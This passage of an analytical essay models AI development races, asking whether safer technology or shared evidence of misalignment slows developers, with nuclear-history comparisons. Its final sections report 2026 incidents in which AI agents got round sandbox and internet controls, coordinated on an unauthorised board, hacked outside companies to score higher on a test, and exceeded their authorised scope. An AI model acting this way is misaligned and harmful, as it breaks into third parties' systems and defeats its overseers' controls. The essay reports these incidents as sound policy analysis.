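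| 2 times | 95% | 32% | 44% | 29% |

If safety research is 1.25 times as productive, developers finish about five weeks sooner, and the chance of catastrophe falls by nine percentage points instead of twelve. If it is twice as productive, they reach a limit, because safety takes 5% of their computing power and leaves at most 95% for other research.

A compulsory safety share has a similar effect. If every developer must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, each puts the remaining 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6%. By Gan's formulas, it would have fallen to about 46% if research had stayed at 50%, so the extra research again cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk. If a common rule also limited the research share, the chance would be 4.1%, because the rule would end the contest for the prize, which is the main driver of the race in Gan's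 baseline.

Gan applies this result to the voluntary accord that leading American companies signed in September 2026, which includes safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. If audits led every developer to do more safety work, they could lower the risk, but developers would offset part of the reduction by going faster. The model does not measure how well such audits work.

These are scenario calculations, not forecasts, because Gan assumes the baseline's 50% research share and 75% chance of catastrophe. Developers in the model also earn no revenue from customers, so a developer can take all the computing power that customers use without losing anything. Real companies depend on that revenue and would probably speed up less.

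The model also gives a reason to be careful about inferring developers' beliefs from their speed. If safety research is only three quarters as productive as in the baseline, developers again raise their research share to 95%, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 89%. They would then learn too little by waiting to justify the longer exposure. Developers may therefore race because they feel safe or because they think delay would not make them safer.

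### When a safer technology raises total risk

Developers in Gan's baseline already accept a 75% chance of catastrophe. Safer technology is more likely to increase the overall risk when developers are still holding back. For example, *Notes on risk compensation* points out that if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements made flying common enough for crashes to increase, and later ones made each flight much safer.

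The post's basic model has a single developer, who chooses how capable an AI to deploy, C, after others have done an amount of safety work, S. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If life without AI is worth 1 to the developer, an AI that avoids catastrophe adds C, and a catastrophe leaves 0, then the developer does best by setting C to S − 1, or to zero if S is below 1.

With S at 1, the developer deploys nothing and survival is certain. With S at 2, it sets C to 1 and survival falls to 61%. With S at 4, it sets C to 3 and survival falls to 47%. The developer accepts more danger because it can now get more in return, not because it makes a mistake. If C could not go above 3, perhaps because nobody knows how to build anything more capable, more safety work would raise survival, to 78% with S at 12.

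*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds a similar pattern in a model of a race between two states. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A state with more knowledge can choose a weaker version that it understands better. Waiting can be worthwhile because a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely. Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster, while a defeated state loses a smaller amount, called enmity.

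In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state has a lead, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk each time a state deploys it. The table applies their rules to that example and varies only the risk of the most powerful version.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
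| 19% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use the most powerful version if the laggard catches up | 10% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version | 17% |
| 10% | Both always use the most powerful version | 11% |
| 6% | Both always use the most powerful version | 6% |

Reducing the most powerful version's risk of disaster from 22% to 16% more than quadruples the chance that the race ends in disaster. Even when that risk is 6%, the race is more dangerous than it was at 22%. These are best cases, since Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available.

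Greater enmity never makes the race safer in this model, but it makes safety improvements more likely to help. Hostile states may already be using the most powerful versions of their technology, so they have less room to respond to a safety improvement by switching to a more powerful one. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results with rival powers until the most powerful technologies have become much safer. They also suggest that researchers could make a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it instead. This advice would be hard to follow, because it depends on how close the states are to changing their behaviour. The paper is also a preliminary draft.

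### False reassurance

Developers may also overrate a safety technique. Suppose the two developers in the game from the first section both correctly put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, and both pace. A new technique then reduces the actual risk to 10%. The table shows how the outcome depends on what they believe about the technique. Payoffs are true expected values.

| Situation | Actual risk | Perceived risk | What both do | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff for each |
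|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technique | 15% | 15% | Pace | 0% | 0.50 |
| They judge the technique correctly | 10% | 10% | Pace | 0% | 0.50 |
| They overrate the technique | 10% | 6% | Race | 10% | 0.05 |
| A better technique, judged correctly | 6% | 6% | Race | 6% | 0.23 |

When the developers overrate the technique, their perceived risk falls below the lower threshold of 7.5%, so both race. The chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 10% even though the technology is safer. The last row shows that safer technology can raise the chance of catastrophe without any mistake, but mistakes make this possible at higher levels of danger. If developers always perceive 60% of the actual risk, they race whenever the actual risk is below 12.5%.

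One reassured developer is enough. If A perceives a 6% risk and B correctly perceives 10%, A races and B copies it.

Distrust can cause a reversal even if both developers judge the technique correctly. A developer that perceives a 15% risk paces unless it thinks there is more than a 74% chance that its rival will race no matter what. At a 10% risk, that threshold is 37%. Two developers that each see a 50% chance of facing such a rival would therefore pace before the technique lowers the risk from 15% to 10%, and race afterwards.

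But if two developers at 15% are already racing out of distrust, the technique reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 10%, even if both overrate the technique, because neither was holding back before.

Some extra risk can also be worth taking. If delay cuts the prize to 0.7, as in earlier examples, the two developers do better by racing when the actual risk is below 3.3%. But each would race against a pacing rival whenever it perceives a risk below about 11%.

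Developers could easily overrate a technique that improves an AI's behaviour in tests more than it reduces the danger, because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested.

### Have AI companies sped up because of safety progress?

No published study seems to have measured whether safer AI makes developers race faster. *Notes on risk compensation* asked readers for estimates of risk compensation in fields that could threaten human survival, and none of the replies supplied one. The post gives reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's ratings of its answers, as a possible example. This makes AI more reliable, so it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. But it also makes AI more useful, which would be a reason to release more models even if nobody felt safer.

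Companies may take years to respond to a safety advance by racing faster, so a researcher who sees no change in the months after publishing a result can't conclude that it had no effect on the race. In the meantime, the advance makes accidents less likely.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that danger may not be people's main concern in a race. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more and moved them forward faster, but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. Falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development. If companies also respond mainly to their position, safer technology would change their speed less than these models predict. However, the participants were people playing a game, not companies, and they risked only their own payoffs.

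Anthropic has openly tied its speed to safety progress by postponing the training of its next flagship model. If it resumes because its safeguards have improved, safety progress will have allowed it to go faster, as the company intended. This is sensible if the safeguards are as good as Anthropic believes, but dangerous if it has overrated them.

One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* argued that companies currently show little restraint, so safety work can't reduce it much. The author mostly agreed, but thought there was a good chance this would change once AI offered both great rewards and great danger. Anthropic's delay is a small sign of such a change. If companies hold back more because of the danger, an overrated safety technique can do more harm.

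The same reader replied that much safety work also reveals danger. Tests and studies of how AI systems fail can help developers reach similar views of the risk, making it less likely that one unusually unworried developer will press ahead. Another reader suggested that when people overrate a safety measure, they should be told how little it has achieved. In the game, a test that corrected both developers' estimates from 6% to 10% would let them pace again, as long as each trusted the other to do the same.

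## In theory, does sharing evidence of misalignment slow a race?

A test that reveals danger slows a race only if it changes the choice of a developer that would otherwise have raced. Evidence of misalignment, such as an AI that switches off its own monitoring, affects how dangerous developers think racing is, while news of a rival's progress affects who they think is likely to win. These two kinds of information can have opposite effects on whether developers race, and a single announcement often contains both.

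### How far evidence moves an estimate

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose an AI would switch off its monitoring in a test 60% of the time if racing were going to end in catastrophe, and 20% of the time if not. If the AI does switch it off, the likelihood ratio of that evidence is 60/20, or 3.

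By Bayes' rule, a developer that sees this evidence multiplies its estimated odds of catastrophe by 3. An optimist who starts at a probability of 2% moves from odds of 2 to 98 to odds of 6 to 98, or 5.8%. A pessimist who starts at 15% moves from 15 to 85 to 45 to 85, or 34.6%.

In the two-developer game, both developers were racing before they saw the evidence. The optimist's risk estimate is still below the lower threshold of 7.5%, so it keeps racing. The pessimist's is now above the upper threshold of 23.1%, so it paces alone. The table shows the effect of evidence of different strengths, assuming the actual risk from racing is 30%.

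| Likelihood ratio | Optimist's estimate | Pessimist's estimate | Result | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 2.0% | 15.0% | Both race | 30% |
| 1.5 | 3.0% | 20.9% | Both race | 30% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 34.6% | Pessimist paces alone | 24% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 46.9% | Both pace | 0% |
| 10 | 16.9% | 63.8% | Both pace | 0% |

The pessimist changes course at a ratio of 1.7 and the optimist at about 4, so evidence between those strengths persuades only the pessimist.

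Shared evidence can also make a disagreement look worse. At a likelihood ratio of 3, the gap between the two estimates grows from 13 to 29 percentage points, although both developers accept the evidence and update correctly. They still disagree because they started from different priors and the evidence multiplies both developers' odds by the same number.

Two independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 9, which would raise the optimist's estimate to 15.5%. But if two companies train their models in similar ways, both findings may come from the same flaw, and the second would then add little. Developers may also disagree about how strong the evidence is. An optimist that blames a badly designed test might give a finding a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3 and end up at 3%. An optimist that starts at 0.1% would need a ratio of 81 to reach the lower threshold.

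Sharing matters most when two developers are both slightly below that threshold. Suppose each puts the risk at 6%, and one finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Its own estimate rises to 16.1%, so it would now pace if its rival did. If it keeps the finding to itself, its rival races, so it races too and expects a payoff of −0.22. If it shares the finding and the rival believes it, both estimates are 16.1%, so both can pace, and each expects a payoff of 0.50.

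### When more danger makes restraint possible

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out what two firms do at different levels of danger when each can see the other's speed and respond to it. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, can happen only while the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

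If both firms slow from top speed to the speed of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss from its own. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh use these two amounts as cutoffs for the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster at which racing from a safe starting point would be worth as much as it actually is.

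In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | What two firms can do when they start level with safety research |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race; lasting restraint is not an equilibrium |
| 0.5 to 1 | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pace; racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium |

At a hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.40 times a firm's starting profit rate and racing together is worth 0.34 times, so both firms would rather pace together. But a firm can't bring this about by slowing down alone. In the example, a firm with a small lead gets slightly less by waiting for a rival that never slows down than by racing from the start.

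The firms in this model already know the hazard, so they receive no new evidence. But the model's cutoffs suggest that if shared evidence raised both firms' estimates of the hazard from 0.4 to 0.7, restraint would become possible, though each would still have to expect the other to hold back. If the evidence raised them to 1.1, a race would no longer sustain itself.

Persuading one firm is not enough to slow a race. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm that starts level with its rival can guarantee itself at least the payoff from a joint race by racing, whatever its rival does. A firm that still puts the hazard at 0.4 prefers this payoff to the payoff from pacing, so it races.

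Bad news can also make these firms race, such as news that safety research is slower than they thought. If g turned out to be 0.25 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would rise to 0.75 and 1.5. At a hazard of 0.7, the firms could previously have paced, but now they would race because pacing would mean giving up more growth.

Evidence can also arrive too late to stop a race, because AI that already exists stays dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety research. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, if two equally advanced firms learned how far behind safety research was, they would pause only if it could catch up within about 0.12 units of time, roughly a ninth of the average time until disaster at that hazard rate.

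### Why the size of the disaster may not matter

Tan comes to a much gloomier conclusion by looking at the moment when a developer decides whether to deploy an advanced AI. Deploying costs I. With probability π the AI works as intended and is worth V to the developer that deployed it. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each developer D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, deploying is better than letting the rival deploy when

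πV − (1 − π)D − I > −(1 − π)D.

The expected cost of a catastrophe is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out, leaving V > I/π. The size of the catastrophe still matters to whether deploying is worthwhile at all, which requires V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π. When V lies between these two thresholds, a developer deploys even though its expected payoff is negative. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

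For example, suppose deploying costs 1, the AI works with probability 0.8 and otherwise causes a catastrophe, and each developer loses 20 in a catastrophe. A developer who expects its rival to deploy otherwise would deploy first if the AI is worth more than 1.25, but with no rival it would deploy only if the AI is worth more than 6.25. If the AI is worth 3, the developer's expected payoff is −2.6 from deploying and −4 from letting its rival deploy.

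Tan therefore doubts that a warning shot, meaning a limited disaster that people survive, would slow a race. He expects it to raise developers' estimates of D, but those estimates don't affect the race here. He makes an exception for a shock severe enough to change the payoffs, for instance by prompting governments to make developers liable or make the winner share the prize.

But a warning shot can also change the probability of misalignment, which does not cancel out. If evidence lowered π, the probability that the AI is aligned, from 0.8 to 0.5, a developer would deploy only if the AI were worth more than 2 times what it costs to deploy, instead of 1.25 times. This higher threshold deters deployment only when the prize is modest. If the AI is worth 20 times what it costs to deploy, a developer deploys unless it puts the chance of misalignment above 95%.

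Tan's model differs from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly in how the rival responds. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, so a developer that waits merely lets the rival deploy an AI that is just as dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the rival can see a pause and match it.

In the two-developer game, if a racer always beat a pacer, the upper threshold would be 100%, so no evidence short of certainty would make a developer pace alone. But the lower threshold would be 10%, and two developers with estimates above it could still pace together. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5.4 would raise the optimist's estimate from 2% to 10%. Tan's cancellation therefore removes the reason to pace alone but leaves the reason to pace together, as long as each developer has time to see what the other is doing. Because of that condition, his argument fits the last days before a deployment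 better than the years before it.

### Whose AI misbehaved

Tan's equation for a developer that thinks itself safer than its rival gives evidence a larger role, and sometimes a harmful one. Such a developer deploys when V exceeds

(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self,

where π_self and π_rival are the probabilities it gives to its own AI and its rival's working as intended. The term with D in it is the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the catastrophe and so lowers the bar for deploying, which is why Tan concludes that a warning shot would speed up a race between developers that think this way.

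Whether sharing evidence of misalignment slows a race depends on which AI the evidence is about. Suppose that deploying lowers a developer's payoff by 1, a catastrophe lowers it by 2, and the developer puts the risk from its own AI at 10% and from its rival's at 30%. The table shows the results of Tan's equation after the developer sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.

| What the evidence concerns | Perceived risk, own AI | Perceived risk, rival's AI | Value at which it deploys |
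|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 10% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Both AIs | 25% | 56% | 0.50 |
| Only its own AI | 25% | 30% | 1.20 |
| Only its rival's AI | 10% | 56% | 0.08 |

Evidence about AI in general widens the gap between the two risks, so this developer deploys sooner. If it had put both risks at 10%, the same evidence would have raised the bar from 1.11 to 1.33, making it wait longer. Evidence about its own AI also makes it wait longer, while evidence about its rival's AI makes it deploy almost regardless of what the AI is worth.

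A company that publishes its own failures may slow itself down while convincing its rivals that they are safer and so must win the race. It can reduce this effect by showing that the failures come from a training method its rivals also use.

### News about who is ahead

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study information about progress. Two states trade safety against performance, much as the teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but the better performer doesn't always win. In one version neither state knows either's capability, in another each knows only its own, and in a third each knows both.

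When both states know everything, they may find that they are far apart and take more care, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. Suppose that the better performer always wins and that losing is nearly as bad as a disaster (0.9 on a scale where 1 means equally bad). By the formulas for this case, a leader ahead by 0.45 in capability chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. A leader ahead by 0.09 chooses 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance.

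Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is usually safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except when small leads decide the race. In the example they plot, secrecy becomes safer once a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. A race in which neither state knows even its own capability is always at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own.

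They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles and it had 40. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, had the opposite effect. It showed that the Soviets were ahead and that Washington had underestimated their progress, and President Eisenhower sped up the American programme. These cases fit the model but don't test it, since many other things influenced both governments.

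Openness about progress also helps developers keep a promise of restraint, because the longer a cheat's new AI stays hidden, the larger the lead it can build. In the example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's formula shows that restraint can survive if AI stays hidden for up to about 0.2 units of time when the hazard is a constant 0.7, and up to about 0.6 units when it is 0.9. Evidence of greater danger therefore makes hidden progress less of a threat to restraint. Fudenberg and Koh also suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the time that AI stays hidden.

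Sharing evidence of danger can accidentally reveal a developer's progress. Suppose the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2 and would raise a rival's estimate of the risk from 6% to 11.3%. A rival that thinks it is level with the developer would then match its restraint. But if the evidence also shows that the developer is far enough ahead to have a 90% chance of winning, the rival's lower threshold rises to 13.5%, which is above its estimate, so it races.

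Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe related risks in sharing safety research. Joint work can reveal military secrets or help a rival catch up, and some safety techniques also make AI more useful. They think shared protocols and methods for verifying what others are doing are among the safer subjects for joint work. They point out that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

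### Knowing where the danger starts

Evidence of where a danger begins may be more useful than evidence that it exists. Economists have studied this with laboratory games about climate change, in which players can pay towards cutting emissions and everyone loses money if the group does too little to stay below a dangerous threshold. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups that know the threshold usually stay below it, but when they don't know exactly where it is, cooperation collapses and catastrophe is almost certain.

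*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* credits Barrett and Dannenberg with the explanation. A player who knows the threshold wants to contribute as long as enough others do, but uncertainty about the threshold turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

For example, suppose that ten countries can each make one cut in emissions at a cost of 1, and that a catastrophe would cost each of them 10. If they all know that eight cuts would prevent it and seven countries have made theirs, another country will spend 1 to save itself 10. Now suppose that the number of cuts needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20. Each cut then reduces the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, which is worth only 0.5 to the country making it. No country acting in its own interest makes a cut, even though ten cuts together would be worth 5 to each country.

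By analogy, developers may find it easier to agree to stop before AI gains a specific ability that tests can detect than to agree to stop "before AI becomes dangerous". Uncertain evidence may still be worth sharing, because the same review reports that an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold at all.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because the players in these games all faced the same uncertainty, whereas developers disagree about where the danger begins. Also, one developer's caution can't undo a catastrophe that another has caused, the way one country's extra cuts can make up for another's failure to cut.

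### Why a rival might doubt a warning

So far, we have assumed that every developer believes the evidence it is shown. But a leader that warns of danger may want its rivals to slow down so that it can keep its lead, and rivals that can't repeat its test have only its word to go on.

Suppose a leader's test raises an alarm 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it is not. A rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader would announce an alarm whatever the test showed. The rival would then expect an announcement 80% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it is not, so the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.33. An announcement would raise an optimist's probability that the danger is real only from 2% to 2.6%, and a pessimist's from 15% to 19%, so neither would change course.

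Better tests can't fully solve this problem. If a rival thinks there is a probability f that the leader would raise the alarm regardless, the ratio can't exceed 1/f, even with a perfect test. To reach the ratio of about 4 that would move the optimist, f can be at most about one in four. A leader can avoid this limit by letting rivals or independent researchers rerun the test.

Companies may also hide bad results, but in some conditions others can infer from their silence that the results were bad. Suppose everyone knows that a company has tested its AI and that the estimated risk was 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% or 18%, each equally likely beforehand. The company wants to look safe, and can either publish the result in a form others can check or say nothing.

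If outsiders assumed that a silent company had the average result of 10%, a company with a result of 2% or 6% would publish it. The remaining results would average 14%, so a company with 10% would publish too. That would raise the average to 16%, and a company with 14% would publish. Only a company with 18% would have nothing to gain by publishing, so outsiders could infer its result from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

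The argument fails if outsiders don't know whether the company ran the test. If there is an even chance that it didn't, they should take silence to mean a risk of about 11.7%. A company that found 14% or 18% can then say nothing and look safer than it is. Unravelling also stops if publishing would expose trade secrets, or if others can't check the result.

Requiring companies to run certain tests and publish the results would close the first gap, but merely requiring them to publish whatever they find could make matters worse, because they might avoid looking.

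In the game, a company would like its rivals to think that AI is dangerous, because they are then more likely to pace. But it may want customers, investors and regulators to think that its own AI is safe. A public warning reaches all of them, so the company has something to lose by giving one, which makes the warning more believable.

### Letting outsiders judge the risk

Independent assessors could address both problems, because they gain nothing by frightening a company's rivals or reassuring its customers. The AI Futures Project proposes capping the risk of existential catastrophe that each leading company may run in a month, for example at 1%, with independent assessors estimating the risk. A company that exceeded the cap would have to slow down, even if it thought its own AI was safe.

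*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a company could obey such a ceiling without falling more than a year behind its full-speed schedule. The scenario again assumes an 18-month race at full speed. Without any safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the company has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months.

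Under a risk ceiling, evidence of misalignment that doubled the assessors' estimate of the danger would require the company to halve the risk once more, adding at least 2.9 months to the shortest schedule that obeys the ceiling. In the two-developer game, the same evidence raises an optimist's estimate only from 2% to 3.9%, which is too little to change the optimist's decision.

Whether the company can also meet the deadline depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Gan also describes a policy that would meet both if safety research were 69% as productive as he assumes. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Computing power grows so fast that development then needs only an eighth of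 the company's computers instead of half, and the rest continue to work on safety. At that level of productivity, the chance of catastrophe would be 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the scenario. But customers would get no service for two and a half years.

How well the ceiling works depends on the assessors' judgement. A limit on a company's computer use requires inspectors to monitor chips, but this rule requires them to estimate the danger itself. If they consistently estimated the danger at half its true level, the combined chance of catastrophe from all three leading companies at the ceiling would be 9.4% a month instead of 4.8%.

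Gan also assumes that the company obeys, and he does not model its rival. Instead, he limits the delay to one year, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped. An optimistic rival that rejected the assessors' estimate could use that year to catch up.

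## Has public evidence of danger slowed a race in practice?

Race models differ on whether a warning would slow developers down, and only a few historical cases test this. The closest earlier cases involve nuclear weapons, which were also developed in a race and threatened people on every side. The AI industry had its own warning in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers.

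### The bomb that might have ignited the air

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley, California, to plan the atomic bomb. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, travelled to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, in person. Compton later recalled that they agreed the bomb must never be built unless calculations ruled the danger out, even if that meant a Nazi victory. In the two-developer game, they would have paced whatever their rival did.

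They never had to act on this. Hans Bethe soon found weaknesses in Teller's reasoning, and later calculations showed that the burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, after the United States had exploded several bombs. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and there were no good experiments to check it against.

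Only a small circle of scientists and officials knew about the question. Germany's leaders had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that this prospect displeased Hitler. But Germany gave up on a wartime bomb mainly because it did not expect to finish in time. The Americans did not learn this until late 1944, so for two years they raced against a rival that had dropped out.

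The Castle Bravo test showed how badly a calculation about nuclear reactions could go wrong. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7. The designers had assumed it would play almost no part, but fast neutrons split it and produced extra fusion fuel. The calculation that ruled out igniting the atmosphere also depended on knowing how nuclei react.

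Fallout from the 1954 Castle Bravo test sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that year, so this warning became public. The United States still finished its series of tests that spring. The three nuclear powers of the time stopped testing from late 1958 until 1961, and in 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the air but allowed them underground. The American stockpile grew more than tenfold between 1954 and 1963. The warning eventually helped move testing underground, but it did little to slow the arms race.

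### Nuclear winter

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war could fill the air with smoke. The next year, five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, estimated that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to bring freezing temperatures to the interiors of continents for weeks or months. A country that launched a large attack might therefore ruin its own harvests even if nobody fired back.

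These scientists presented their results at a public conference in Washington in late 1983, which Soviet scientists joined by satellite from Moscow. A Soviet climate model gave similar results. By 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had used a more detailed model and predicted a milder cooling, closer to autumn than to winter.

The effect of nuclear winter research on policy is disputed. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the danger strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, both of which it already favoured. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader that year, said long afterwards that the models had been a great stimulus to act. The world's stockpile of nuclear weapons peaked in 1986, and the next year the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. But the Soviet economy was struggling, the Chernobyl reactor had exploded,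 and Gorbachev had other reasons to want lower military spending. His recollection is some evidence that the science mattered to the Soviet side, but it doesn't show how much.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The company had been testing several models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and that one internal-only research model was behind most of the incident. The agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and did all this to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported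 in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, both independent groups, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore did not cover what OpenAI had known or done before that week.

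OpenAI already had plenty of evidence in that earlier period. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, and failed to act on them. Development did not slow until the agents had harmed somebody outside the company. Perhaps nobody senior had understood the earlier signs, in which case the attack did change minds. Or perhaps a developer can ignore a private warning without consequence, but faces angry victims, reporters and senators when the warning is public.

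According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the first in April. The disclosure made it harder to treat the July attack as one company's mistake. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

How much either disclosure should change an estimate of catastrophe risk depends on how one interprets it. People worried about misalignment would expect to see agents that deceive their makers and sacrifice themselves for a group. But these agents were taking a hacking test, with reduced safeguards, on infrastructure that had security holes. A sceptic could think such an attack nearly as likely if advanced AI turns out to be controllable as if it doesn't, and would then barely change an estimate of 2%. In the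 game, an optimist at 2% will pace alongside a rival only after seeing evidence that is about four times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not.

### How long the companies slowed down

The table shows the main slowdowns between July and September 2026.

| Company | What it held back | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The July attack, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking | About two weeks, but until 28 August for its largest planned run |
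| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests, and training in higher-risk environments | Breaches by its own models | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent that got round limits on internet access | Unclear whether it had ended by early December |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No new date when the news broke |

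OpenAI gave both reasons for its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. Heath (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had also moved resources to safety. OpenAI gave the dates of the restart in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic gave details of its August pause in a post published on 31 August. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved.

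OpenAI began offering a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers on 3 September, less than a week after its first pause ended and its largest training run restarted. On 20 September, an agent in a training task got past its internet restrictions, so the new safeguards evidently had gaps. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that the agent reached a public chatbot service and caused a leak of users' images. The Turkish report also mentions unauthorised access to government websites among the incidents that led to the second pause.

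On 30 November, OpenAI said the September pause had "a real competitive cost". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that the company increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. A developer between the two thresholds faces the same problem. No other leading company is known to have paused its training in response.

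Rivals cannot always see a developer's restraint when it happens. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on the sceptical blog Tech Trenches. The delay began long before the July attack, so the attack did not cause it. If rivals didn't know at the time how much Anthropic was giving up, they could not match it.

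### What the heads of the companies said

In July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, staff at AI companies asked Washington for tools to pace AI. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), drew more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It gives the automation of AI research as its reason and doesn't mention the July attack. It also says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

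The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. No company is known to have slowed down because of the statement.

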